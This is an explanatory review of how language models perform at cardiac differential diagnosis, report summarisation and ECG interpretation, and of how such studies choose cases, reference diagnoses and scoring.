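# Language models for differential diagnosis of heart disease: the evidence clinicians need before relying on them

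## Heart disease, differential diagnosis and language models

A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, ordered by how likely each one is or how dangerous it would be to miss. Doctors draw it up from their own knowledge, reference sources and colleagues' suggestions. They can now also ask a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to free-text questions. Heart disease is a demanding use for these models because several dangerous conditions cause the same symptoms but need different treatment within hours.

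*HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain, breathlessness and heavy sweating, and names three diseases a doctor may suspect. In a heart attack (myocardial infarction), a clot usually blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle, and the muscle begins to die. In an aortic dissection, the inner lining of the aorta (the main artery leaving the heart) tears, and blood forces its way into the artery wall. In a pulmonary embolism, a clot, often from a leg vein, lodges in the arteries of the lung, and the right side of the heart strains to pump blood past it. All three can cause pain and breathlessness. Sweating does very little to distinguish them, because it is the body's response to pain or falling blood pressure.

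Treatment for one of these diseases can kill a patient who has another. For a heart attack with a fully blocked artery, the *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (Rao, 2025) sets a goal of opening the artery with a balloon or stent within 90 minutes of first medical contact. If the patient cannot have that procedure within 120 minutes, doctors give a clot-dissolving drug instead. Patients also take aspirin and a second drug that stops platelets from clumping. Doctors treat pulmonary embolism with anticoagulants, which keep clots from growing. For the most severe categories, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) adds clot-dissolving drugs or physical removal of the clot.

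Aortic dissection needs nearly the opposite treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *2022 ACC/AHA Aortic Disease Guideline Key Perspectives* (2022) recommends beta-blockers first, to lower systolic blood pressure below 120 mmHg and bring the pulse to between 60 and 80 beats per minute. It recommends immediate surgery when a tear in the ascending aorta (a type A dissection) has cut off blood to the kidneys, gut or legs. Drugs that prevent or dissolve clots worsen bleeding from a torn aorta, so Rao lists even a suspected dissection as an absolute contraindication to clot-dissolving treatment.

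Case reports show how doctors can miss an aortic dissection. *A successfully thrombolysed acute inferior myocardial infarction* (Tsigkas, Kasimis and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient whose heart attack seemed to respond well to a clot-dissolving drug. A type A dissection had caused the heart attack, and the patient died. Two diseases on the list can therefore both be present, and a correct diagnosis can be dangerously incomplete. In *Aortic Dissection With Pseudoaneurysm Formation Masquerading as Pulmonary Embolism*, doctors gave heparin, an anticoagulant, for a suspected embolism and possible heart attack. They looked again at the aorta only after the patient's haemoglobin fell with no visible bleeding.

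Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, reviewed 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden and found 98 patients with an acute aortic syndrome, meaning a dissection or one of two related disorders of the aortic wall. Emergency doctors missed 16 of them, and in 7 of those the working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome (heart attack or unstable angina). Misdiagnosis was more common in an older meta-analysis cited in *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection*, with 562 misdiagnoses among 1,663 dissections. Schönbeck and colleagues think wider access to CT scanning explains much of the improvement.

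The base rates make the error easy to understand. Between 10% and 25% of emergency patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, according to *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*. For acute aortic syndrome, Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues (2024), in *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome*, give one in 980 visits for chest pain without injury. That is roughly 100 to 250 coronary cases for each aortic one, so a list ordered by likelihood places dissection near the bottom. A list ordered by danger must place it higher, because type A dissection without surgery kills about 0.5% of patients per hour over the first two days, as Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection*.

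### How tests change the list

The first test is the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version covers ten seconds from twelve angles. It shows the rhythm, how the electrical signal spreads, and signs that muscle is short of blood. Rao recommends that a trained clinician read an ECG within ten minutes of the patient's arrival. If it shows ST elevation, a shift in one segment of the trace, heart attack becomes the leading diagnosis, but a normal trace does not rule one out. In a US registry that Rao cites, the first ECG did not show ST-elevation heart attack in 11% of patients eventually diagnosed with it. A repeat within 90 minutes showed it in 72% of those patients.

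Blood tests help doctors refine the list of possible diagnoses further. Troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, rises or falls over a few hours in a heart attack, and two low, steady readings an hour or two apart make one very unlikely. But other causes of heart injury also raise troponin. D-dimer, a fragment left when clots break down, helps doctors rule out embolism in patients at low risk, but it was also raised in 55 of the 59 Swedish aortic patients who had the test.

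Each of these results can mislead a doctor. ST shifts were more common in the dissections and related disorders that Swedish doctors missed than in those they caught. (The paper's text gives 43% against 15%, but its table gives 54% against 14%.) Troponin was above normal in 7 of 13 missed patients and 23 of 70 recognised ones, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Xiao and colleagues found studies linking both a raised troponin and an ECG resembling a coronary syndrome to delayed diagnosis of dissection.

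One of the Swedish patients, in their forties, came in with chest pain, low blood pressure and a slow pulse. The ECG showed no sign of reduced blood supply to the heart, and troponin was normal. Six hours later the pain worsened and a new ECG showed an ST-elevation heart attack, which seemed to explain the symptoms. A coronary angiogram then revealed a dissection, and the patient's heart stopped before anyone could intervene.

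CT with contrast dye usually shows which of the three diseases a patient has, but clinicians first have to choose the scan. The dye reaches the lung arteries before the aorta and coronary arteries, so radiographers time the scan for the suspected disease. *Single-Bolus Sequential Triple-Rule-Out CT Angiography* reserves the combined "triple rule-out" scan for stable patients in whom at least two of the three diseases remain a serious concern; otherwise a targeted scan is generally better. The order of the differential diagnosis therefore determines which scan the patient gets, and that scan may not be suited to detecting a disease that nobody listed. A language model's suggestion could change the choice of scan.

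Other cardiac tests answer slower or narrower questions:

- An echocardiogram uses ultrasound to show the beating heart: how well the chambers squeeze, whether valves leak or have narrowed, and whether fluid surrounds the heart. It sometimes shows a dissection too, and it raised or confirmed that diagnosis in three of the 16 missed Swedish cases.
- Cardiac magnetic resonance (CMR) gives detailed pictures of the heart muscle itself, including scar and swelling. It is too slow for most emergencies, but it can later separate a heart attack from inflammation of the muscle.
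- Ambulatory rhythm monitoring records the heartbeat during ordinary life, for hours or days with a portable recorder or patch and for much longer with an implant. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, note its value for infrequent rhythm disturbances, which a ten-second ECG will usually miss.

Many ECG machines also print a computerised reading, but much of what a language model receives is text that a person wrote about the test. *Natural Language Processing for Cardiology* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a decade of software for cardiology text and found that 82% of the data sources were health records, including reports on ECGs, echocardiograms, CT and CMR.

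Such a report contains findings, which are what the reader observed ("right ventricle enlarged and contracting poorly, left ventricle normal"), and an impression, which is what the reader concludes ("right heart strain, consider pulmonary embolism"). Drawing that conclusion takes judgement, since long-standing lung disease can also enlarge the right ventricle, and the reader may lean towards whatever the referring doctor asked about. Anyone judging a language model needs to know whether it received the whole report or only the findings, because a model with the whole report can name embolism by copying the impression instead of making the inference itself.

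### How a language model answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer, given a question, is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

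Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Further training rewards answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. Many recent models write out intermediate working before they answer, which helps with hard problems, but they generate this working the same way they generate the answer. Token selection often involves some chance, so the same question can produce a different list of diagnoses the second time.

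Given a description of a patient with chest pain, a language model is likely to continue with "myocardial infarction" because much medical writing about such patients does. This is often the right answer, but the model does not examine the patient, and it can describe a dissection just as easily when the patient doesn't have one. Fluency shows only that the model has learned how medical prose is written. A statement that the input does not support, such as an imaging finding absent from the report, is called a hallucination. A stated confidence of "90% likely" is also generated text, and nobody should treat it as a measured probability until someone has counted how often such statements prove right.

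Omissions are harder to spot than inventions, because nothing in a fluent paragraph shows what is missing. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test in which Bing Chat left out key first-aid steps for a heart attack in 5 to 9 of 20 cases. Models have improved enormously since then, so that rate is out of date, but omissions are still hard for readers to notice.

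Developers try to ground a model's answers in sources. Software searches the web or a fixed library of guidelines and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input before it answers. HeartAgent does this with cardiology textbooks and guidelines. This method gives the model newer information and gives the clinician sources to check. It can still fail if the search returns the wrong passage or the model misinterprets the right one.

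Sources also disagree. Schönbeck and colleagues, writing in late 2025, repeat the traditional figure that untreated aortic syndrome adds 1–2% to mortality every hour. Xiao and colleagues trace that figure to data from the 1950s and give a newer one of 0.5%. Papers also differ on what American guidelines recommend about D-dimer. Thokala and colleagues write that the guidelines give the test no role in suspected aortic syndrome, while Ren, Essat and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the aortic dissection detection risk score*, write that American guidance treats a low result as possibly useful for ruling it out. The two papers share an author and appeared in the same year; perhaps they relied on different editions. A model could cite either paper accurately without telling the clinician that the other disagrees.

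### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers measure the accuracy of a diagnostic method by comparing its results with a reference diagnosis, which the study treats as correct. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the method correctly identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly identifies as not having it. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

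A simple rule for suspected aortic syndrome makes a good example. Doctors give one point each for a high-risk condition (such as a known aortic aneurysm), a high-risk type of pain (such as abrupt or tearing) and a high-risk examination finding (such as a missing pulse). They scan anyone with two or three points, and anyone with one point and a raised D-dimer. Ren and colleagues pooled six studies and put the sensitivity of this rule at 93.1% and its specificity at 67.1%. Thokala and colleagues supply two rates of disease: 0.26% among all emergency patients with possible symptoms, and 2.95% among those whom doctors already send for CT. For 10,000 patients in each group, the arithmetic gives:

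| | All with possible symptoms | Those now sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, rule positive | 24 | 275 |
| Disease, rule negative (missed) | 2 | 20 |
| No disease, rule positive (false alarm) | 3,281 | 3,193 |
| No disease, rule negative | 6,693 | 6,512 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A positive result is about eleven times as likely to be right in the second column because the disease is more common there; sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns. Prevalence ranged from 0.3% to 64% in the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed, so a predictive value from one hospital may be of little use in another. Using the same specificity in both columns is also a simplification, since Ren and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a specificity anywhere from 33% to 89%.

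The same counting applies to a language model, but because the model gives a list of diagnoses, someone must first decide what counts as a positive. If any mention of dissection counts, a model that lists dissection for every patient with chest pain has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its lists don't help the doctor work out which patients have a dissection.

The reference diagnosis also needs scrutiny. Thokala and colleagues assume that CT is never wrong about the aorta, which is nearly true, since *Importance of Defining Anatomy* puts its sensitivity and specificity near 98–100%. Heart attack is less clear-cut. In *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score*, the reference was the treating clinicians' diagnosis, which required a change in troponin plus evidence such as symptoms or new ECG changes. A model that uses the same troponin and ECG results will agree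 with that reference partly because both rely on the same data. Some patients never get a reference test, so a patient with an undetected dissection can be counted as healthy. Ren and colleagues rated their two largest studies at high risk of bias for this reason.

The patient with chest pain has ST elevation on the ECG, and the team that places stents is on its way, but a language model ranks aortic dissection first on its list of diagnoses. A CT scan to check for dissection would delay treatment while heart muscle dies if the model is wrong, but going ahead with heart attack treatment could be fatal if it is right. What does the clinician need to know about the model before letting its suggestion change the decision?

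## Summarising a cardiac report and reasoning to a diagnosis

The clinician first needs to know how the model arrived at dissection. It may have copied the word from a report, or it may have inferred the disease from findings that name no disease at all. A model can be reliable at copying and poor at inferring, so a good score on one task says little about the other. This invented echocardiogram report, on a patient with chest pain and breathlessness, can be used for both:

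> Findings: Right ventricle enlarged. Its outer wall barely moves, but its tip contracts normally. Right ventricular wall 4 mm thick (normal). Left ventricle normal, ejection fraction 65%. Pressure in the lung arteries 45 mmHg (raised). Aortic root 44 mm (enlarged). Aortic arch not seen. No fluid around the heart.<br>
> Impression: Acute right heart strain. Suspected pulmonary embolism.

The ejection fraction is the share of a ventricle's blood that it pumps out with each beat. The table lists five things a model could do with this report, from easiest to hardest.

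| Task | A correct answer | An error | How a clinician could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a stated fact | Ejection fraction 65% | "Aortic arch normal" | Find the line in the report |
| Summarise | Right heart strain, suspected embolism, enlarged aortic root, arch not seen | The aorta is missing | Start from the report and look for each abnormal finding in the summary |
| Choose a diagnosis from the findings alone | Embolism, from a set of options | Long-standing lung disease | Ask which findings support the choice, then check them |
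| Propose an open differential | Embolism, heart attack of the right ventricle, aortic dissection | No mention of dissection | Look for a finding that nothing on the list explains |
| Choose the next test | For a stable patient, a CT scan timed to show both the lung arteries and the aorta | A scan timed for the lung arteries only | Ask what each possible result would change |

A model has to infer embolism from the findings if the report has no impression to copy. A right ventricle that has pumped against high pressure for years grows a thick wall. Here the wall thickness is normal, so the strain is probably recent. The left ventricle works well, so left heart failure is an unlikely cause. A clot in the lung arteries fits both of these findings and the raised pressure.

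A heart attack can also leave the right ventricle large and weak, though it doesn't usually raise the pressure in the lung arteries. Aortic dissection remains a possible diagnosis because the aortic root is enlarged. An enlarged aorta is more likely to tear, and a tear can close off the artery that feeds the right ventricle. The report contains none of these links, so the model has to supply them.

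### Extracting stated facts

Extracting data from a report is the easiest task to mark because the answer should be in the report. In *Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction*, van der Loo, van der Valk and colleagues (2025) used Dutch reports on patients with acute coronary syndrome: 1,000 reports of coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries with dye) from 1,000 patients, and 1,000 echocardiogram reports from 736 patients. Two experts labelled every report and settled disagreements by discussion.

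The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o after further training on labelled reports. On 300 echocardiogram reports that it had not seen in training, it graded left ventricular function correctly every time. On 300 angiography reports, it identified the culprit vessel, the artery responsible for the attack, with 87% accuracy, compared with 76% when it was given only instructions and a few examples. The two experts averaged 94% on the same task, but their score is slightly inflated because the correct answers were the ones they had agreed on together.

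The culprit vessel is harder to identify because the report may describe several narrowed arteries, a years-old blockage and a bypass graft without stating plainly which one caused the heart attack. GPT-4o sometimes confused old blockages with new ones. The scoring was also strict, so an answer counted as wrong if it named the right artery but added a branch the experts had not listed.

Some errors began in the reports themselves. A cardiologist might record mild leakage of the mitral valve among the measurements and then write "no dysfunction" in the conclusion. A model that extracts either statement has copied the report accurately, and a clinician will notice the conflict only by reading both.

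A model can also have high accuracy and still be useless. One of the smaller models that van der Loo and colleagues trained labelled every aortic valve as free of dysfunction. Its accuracy for aortic leakage was still 84%, because most of the valves were healthy. When the researchers averaged the share of correct answers across the five possible labels, it scored 20%, the same as any model that always gives one label.

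### Summarising and leaving things out

A summary can go wrong in more ways than an extracted fact can. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, sorts errors into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions of the record.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors to judge a GPT-4 tool built into a hospital's record system. The doctors commented on 147 summaries of real patients' notes. Their most common complaint about content was missing information, which they reported 46 times. They reported confusing information 20 times and invented or wrong information 5 times, and made 71 positive remarks. These are counts of comments, so they don't give an error rate, and they may understate omissions.

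The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, so it sometimes could not process most of a patient's notes. Current models accept far more text, which should reduce omissions from this cause, but the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed.

One of the five errors changed the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the doctor's comment, "severe" in the cardiology note became "moderate" in the summary, though the paper's discussion seems to describe the reverse. Doctors often replace a severely narrowed valve that causes symptoms but usually just monitor a moderately narrowed one, so recording severe stenosis as moderate could delay an operation.

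Published error rates vary enormously:

- Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 450 clinical notes with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.
- Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined 100 emergency visits. Relevant information was missing from 47% of the summaries, although individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.
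- In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarised reports on the removal of clots from stroke patients' brains. Their hallucination rates were 23–25%, and the most common hallucination was the wrong side of the body.
- *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting such studies, gives a published range for hallucinations of 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only two of which tested the model on data from another institution or population.

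Reported rates differ partly because researchers count different things. If 1.47% of sentences contain invented information and the errors are independent, a 20-sentence summary has a 26% chance of containing at least one such sentence. A vendor that quotes a rate should state whether it counts sentences or whole summaries.

When summarising a record, a model can also infer a plausible cause that the record doesn't support. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), a model gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. According to the record, the dose rose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. The summary reported the increase correctly, so a doctor who checked only the dose would miss the error.

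*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes heart failure summaries that link key details to the original documents so that doctors can verify them. The summaries also follow a fixed list of items, which makes gaps more obvious. In a pilot study, doctors often finished their chart reviews faster with these summaries and were no less accurate.

A second model can also look for errors, but it may be weakest at finding invented text. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of errors in radiology reports, about the same share as radiologists. It found 53% of addition errors (text that does not belong in the report), compared with 89% for the best radiologist.

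### From measurements to a report

Writing a report from raw measurements requires judging which values are abnormal and how severely. In *Automated generation of echocardiography reports using artificial intelligence*, Syryca, Gräßer and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, the measurements and a few clinical details for 13 invented patients and 8 real ones, and asked it for findings, a diagnosis and recommendations.

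ChatGPT misinterpreted 16 of 299 measurements (5.3%). In six cases it failed to grade an abnormal value, in four it misjudged a borderline value, and in six it concluded too much from a single number. Two cardiologists jointly rated 18 of the 21 reports fully acceptable and the other three borderline.

The researchers put impossible measurements into two of the invented cases, including a left ventricle 10 mm across and an aorta 600 mm wide. ChatGPT flagged these values and recommended checking the data, but the researchers had told it to mention inconsistencies, and a 600 mm aorta is an obvious error. In practice, a typing error is more likely to produce a believable number, such as 44 mm instead of 34 mm, and the study did not test whether ChatGPT would question one.

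The published report on a healthy 40-year-old woman contains a subtler error. ChatGPT described her inferior vena cava, a large vein that returns blood to the heart, as "normal, collapsible", but the input gave only the vein's width, 9 mm, and not whether it collapsed when she breathed in. Syryca and colleagues list the same assumption as an error for another patient but not for her, so the 5.3% error rate may be slightly too low.

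### From findings to a diagnosis

Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, is a fairly clean test of inference because radiologists diagnose it on CMR using a published rule. The 2018 Lake Louise criteria require at least one sign from T1-based images, which mainly show damaged tissue, and at least one from T2-based images, which show swelling.

In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, Kaya, Gietzen and colleagues (2024) collected 396 reports on suspected myocarditis from eight centres and removed the impressions. They gave GPT-4 the rest of each report with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, plus any blood results the centre had supplied, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether myocarditis was present. Three radiology residents answered the same question from the same text.

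| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed (of 171) | False alarms (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 90% | 78% | 17 | 49 |
| Resident, 1 year of CMR experience | 86% | 90% | 84% | 17 | 37 |
| Resident, 2 years | 89% | 86% | 91% | 24 | 20 |
| Resident, 4 years | 91% | 85% | 96% | 25 | 10 |

GPT-4 missed fewer cases of myocarditis than the most experienced resident but gave almost five times as many false positives. In this group, 43% of patients had myocarditis, and 76% of the model's positive answers were correct. If only 10% had it, about 31% of the positive answers would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

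Blood results may have lowered the model's specificity, which was 82% for patients without a full set of results and 70% for patients with one. The most experienced resident's specificity was 96% in both groups. Kaya and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 mistook raised markers of heart injury for signs of myocarditis when they had another cause. However, the two groups were made up of different patients, so another difference between them could explain the drop.

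Two senior radiologists made the reference diagnosis from the same text, without seeing the images. The 83% accuracy is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with experts who were applying a rule to a written report. If the report described the scan incorrectly, GPT-4 and the radiologists could all reach the same wrong diagnosis. The wording of the findings may also have contained clues to the diagnosis, as Kaya and colleagues acknowledge.

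They ran GPT-4 between March and July 2023, so the result is a historical baseline. The closest test of newer models is *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, three models used the findings from 2,100 coronary CT reports to grade each patient on CAD-RADS, a scale from 0 (no plaque or narrowing) to 5 (a completely blocked artery). GPT-4o was right on 54% of reports, ChatGPT-5 on 80% and DeepSeek-R1 on 83%. Two radiologists who graded the same text agreed with each other on 99.4% of reports.

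Newer models did much better, but they still made errors on a task that needs little clinical judgement, because a fixed rule sets the grade from the narrowings. ChatGPT-5 graded only 42% of category 4B reports correctly. A patient belongs in this category if the left main artery is at least 50% narrowed, or if all three major arteries are 70–99% narrowed, so the model has to combine several facts. It also placed 37 of 900 high-risk patients in category 3 or lower. Thirteen of the 37 had an invasive angiogram within three months, and the results supported the high-risk grade in 11.

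The prompt may account for many of these errors. Rong and colleagues named the scale in their prompt but did not explain its rules. They cite earlier studies in which GPT-4o reached 87% and 93% with more guidance. Stronger models have come out since. A hospital testing one should use the exact prompt that its tool will use.

All these reports also contain a person's interpretation of the images. "Outer wall barely moves" is a judgement by someone who watched the heart beat on a screen. Károlyi and colleagues (2026), who tested GPT-4 on CMR findings from patients with an apparent heart attack but no blocked artery, call such reports "a condensed expert interpretation of imaging findings". Even without the impression, which gives the conclusion of the person who read the scan, a report still contains everything that person noticed, and a model given only text cannot find what they overlooked.

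If a report still includes its impression, the diagnosis is often already stated there. Fang, Nakashima and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, trained a model to extract 31 conditions, including myocarditis and amyloidosis (a build-up of abnormal protein), from CMR impressions and to record whether the reader considered each one present, possible or absent. This is useful for building a research database but would be misleading as a test of diagnosis. A hospital can check whether a tool is copying the impression by running it on the same reports with the impression, without it, and with a deliberately wrong one. If the diagnosis changes to match the wrong impression, the tool is probably copying.

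### Open differentials and the next test

Kaya and colleagues named myocarditis in their question, which made the task easier. When a clinician asks what could explain the findings, the model must first identify myocarditis as a possibility and then weigh the evidence for it. Answering "no" for every patient in the study would have been right 57% of the time.

Listing several diagnoses gives the model more chances to include the right disease, but a correct list must also include unlikely diseases that are dangerous to miss. The clinician can test a list by checking whether it explains each finding. In the invented report, a list of embolism and heart attack doesn't explain the enlarged aortic root.

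The right next test is even harder to define because it depends on which results would change the treatment, how quickly the patient needs an answer and what harm the test could do. More than one choice may be defensible. Syryca and colleagues scored ChatGPT's recommendations on tests, treatment and follow-up from 1 to 3. Its recommendations for all eight real cases scored 3, and those for the invented cases averaged 2.6. None of the 21 patients had a suspected heart attack, embolism or dissection, so the scores provide little evidence about its performance in emergencies.

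In an emergency, a model that leaves aortic dissection off its list of possible diagnoses may also suggest a scan timed only for the lung arteries. If that scan misses the tear, the result may falsely reassure the clinician.

### Models that read the ECG signal

Some models take the ECG trace itself rather than a written description of it, a difference that also matters to regulators. In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) built one that answers free-text questions. One neural network turns short pieces of the signal into lists of numbers. A smaller network converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the question, and the language model writes the answer. The researchers trained the system on 679,112 ECGs from 186,409 patients to describe what an echocardiogram or CMR scan would show, as well as what is visible on the ECG.

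Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote most of the training answers without seeing the ECG trace. Its input was a text record containing the patient's ECG measurements and, in two of the four datasets, CMR or echocardiography results. Its instructions were to use the whole record but answer "as if the insights come purely from ECG interpretation", and to give direct, unambiguous answers.

Training on scan results is reasonable in itself. Thickened heart muscle changes the ECG, and a model may learn associations too faint for a cardiologist to see. Selivanov and colleagues compared ECG-LLM's yes-or-no answers with echocardiograms for 5,442 ECGs, and some of the results were good:

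| Finding on echocardiogram | How common | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened left ventricular wall | 19.5% | 75% | 79% |
| Moderate or severe aortic stenosis | 5.3% | 86% | 55% |
| Ejection fraction of 45% or less | 17.7% | 78% | 42% |
| Moderate or severe mitral leakage | 6.2% | 79% | 24% |
| Moderate or large amount of fluid around the heart | 1.3% | 22% | 6% |

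The training answers could teach the model to assert findings that an ECG can't confirm. Suppose two patients have practically identical ECGs and only one has a leaking mitral valve. The training answer for one describes a leak and the answer for the other describes a healthy valve, both as if read from the trace. An honest answer for either patient would be a probability. Training pushes the model to divide its probability between the two answers, but the clinician sees only the one it writes, in the confident style of the examples. When ECG-LLM reported mitral leakage, it was wrong about three times in four.

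Some of the training answers therefore meet the definition of a hallucination because the ECG did not support them, even though they were true of the patient. When a clinician uses ECG-LLM, its standing instructions prohibit unsupported findings, but many of its training examples may contain them.

The model's explanations have the same weakness. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote step-by-step reasoning from ECG signs to scan results that were already in the record it was given. ECG-LLM could learn from this to give convincing reasons for a conclusion that nobody had drawn from the ECG. A clinician should look for each sign on the ECG and confirm the conclusion with a scan. Selivanov and colleagues write that echocardiography remains necessary for a definitive assessment.

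Two tests checked whether ECG-LLM's answers depend on the signal. When given no ECG, the model responded with a request for one, and when given random noise in place of the trace, it produced incoherent answers. The model therefore does not ignore the ECG altogether, but a particular statement about a valve could still lack support in the trace. Cardiologists have not reviewed the answers on a large scale. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the training answers and also graded ECG-LLM's free-text ECG reports, so its grades may have been biased towards text in its own style. The comparison with echocardiograms avoids that problem.

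Fluid around the heart matters in suspected dissection because a torn aorta can bleed into the sac around the heart. ECG-LLM missed 78% of moderate or large collections of this fluid. In the group the researchers tested, a negative result lowers the chance of such a collection only from 1.3% to about 1.1%.

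## Testing the model alone: cases, correct answers and scores

A model's accuracy score depends on which patients researchers choose, how much they tell the model about each one, how they score the answers, and who determines the correct diagnosis. The same model can look excellent under one set of choices and mediocre under another, so a clinician who reads that a tool is "83% accurate" needs to know what the researchers chose.

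### Which patients the test includes

The most realistic test uses consecutive patients, such as everyone who comes to a hospital with chest pain over some period, whatever the cause. These patients have the usual mix of diseases, and many have nothing seriously wrong. Few have rare diseases, so researchers often select cases instead. When Gendler and colleagues reviewed language models in cardiology, they rated case selection at high risk of bias if a study used simplified cases or did not describe its cases.

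Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on a very hard set of cases and a more typical one. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests with the cost in mind. The 304 hard cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series about puzzling patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and web searches, and 22% without them. On the more typical cases, which came from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

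The journal chooses its cases partly because they are difficult, so the 83% is weak evidence about performance in patients with common diseases. A doctor who always suspected something rare might do fairly well on such cases and badly in a clinic. The physicians were also generalists, and 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle such cases. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they seem to include only patients ill enough to be admitted, not those whom doctors sent home.

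Zhou and colleagues chose a varied set of cases to test HeartAgent, their cardiology system. They used 200 records from MIMIC, a research database of patients at a Boston hospital, 300 records from the University of Minnesota and 30 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Boston records covered 56 cardiac diseases and the Minnesota records 86, an average of only three or four patients per disease. The results show the system's overall performance across a wide range of heart disease, but there were too few patients per disease to show how often it misses any particular one.

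### Early or complete information

A model is most useful while doctors are still choosing between several diagnoses, but it is easier to test on finished records. A finished record may contain the result that settled the diagnosis, such as a CT report of a torn aorta, and once doctors have that result they no longer need the model's help.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case gave the patient's history first, then the examination and test results. At successive stages, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, further tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

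With complete data, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. Their failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. A strict scoring rule explains part of this gap, but the models also did worse on differentials than on final diagnoses under a more lenient measure.

These results are a baseline because Rao and colleagues switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, and gave the models no guidelines to consult. The newest models in the study included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and stronger ones have come out since. In most model families, newer versions did better than older ones.

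Researchers can also test a model at several points in a real patient's care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model at three points from triage (the first quick assessment) to admission. The model's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Separate scores for each point are more useful than a single figure, because a model that recognises dissection only at admission cannot influence the choice of the first scan.

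In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, MAI-DxO starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis and has to ask for further information. It can ask questions, order tests or commit to an answer. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case and supplies the results.

If MAI-DxO orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result. Replying "not available" instead would reveal which tests the patient's own doctors thought worthwhile. But an invented result may be wrong for that patient, and it could hint at the diagnosis because the gatekeeper works from the full text of the case. The evaluation therefore measures how well the system investigates a simulated patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to real patients.

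### Cases the model may have seen in training

Developers train language models on public text, which may include published cases and their solutions. A model that has memorized a solution will get the case right without reasoning about the patient. The MSD Manual cases are on the web, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out this problem. It also applies to any case published in a journal.

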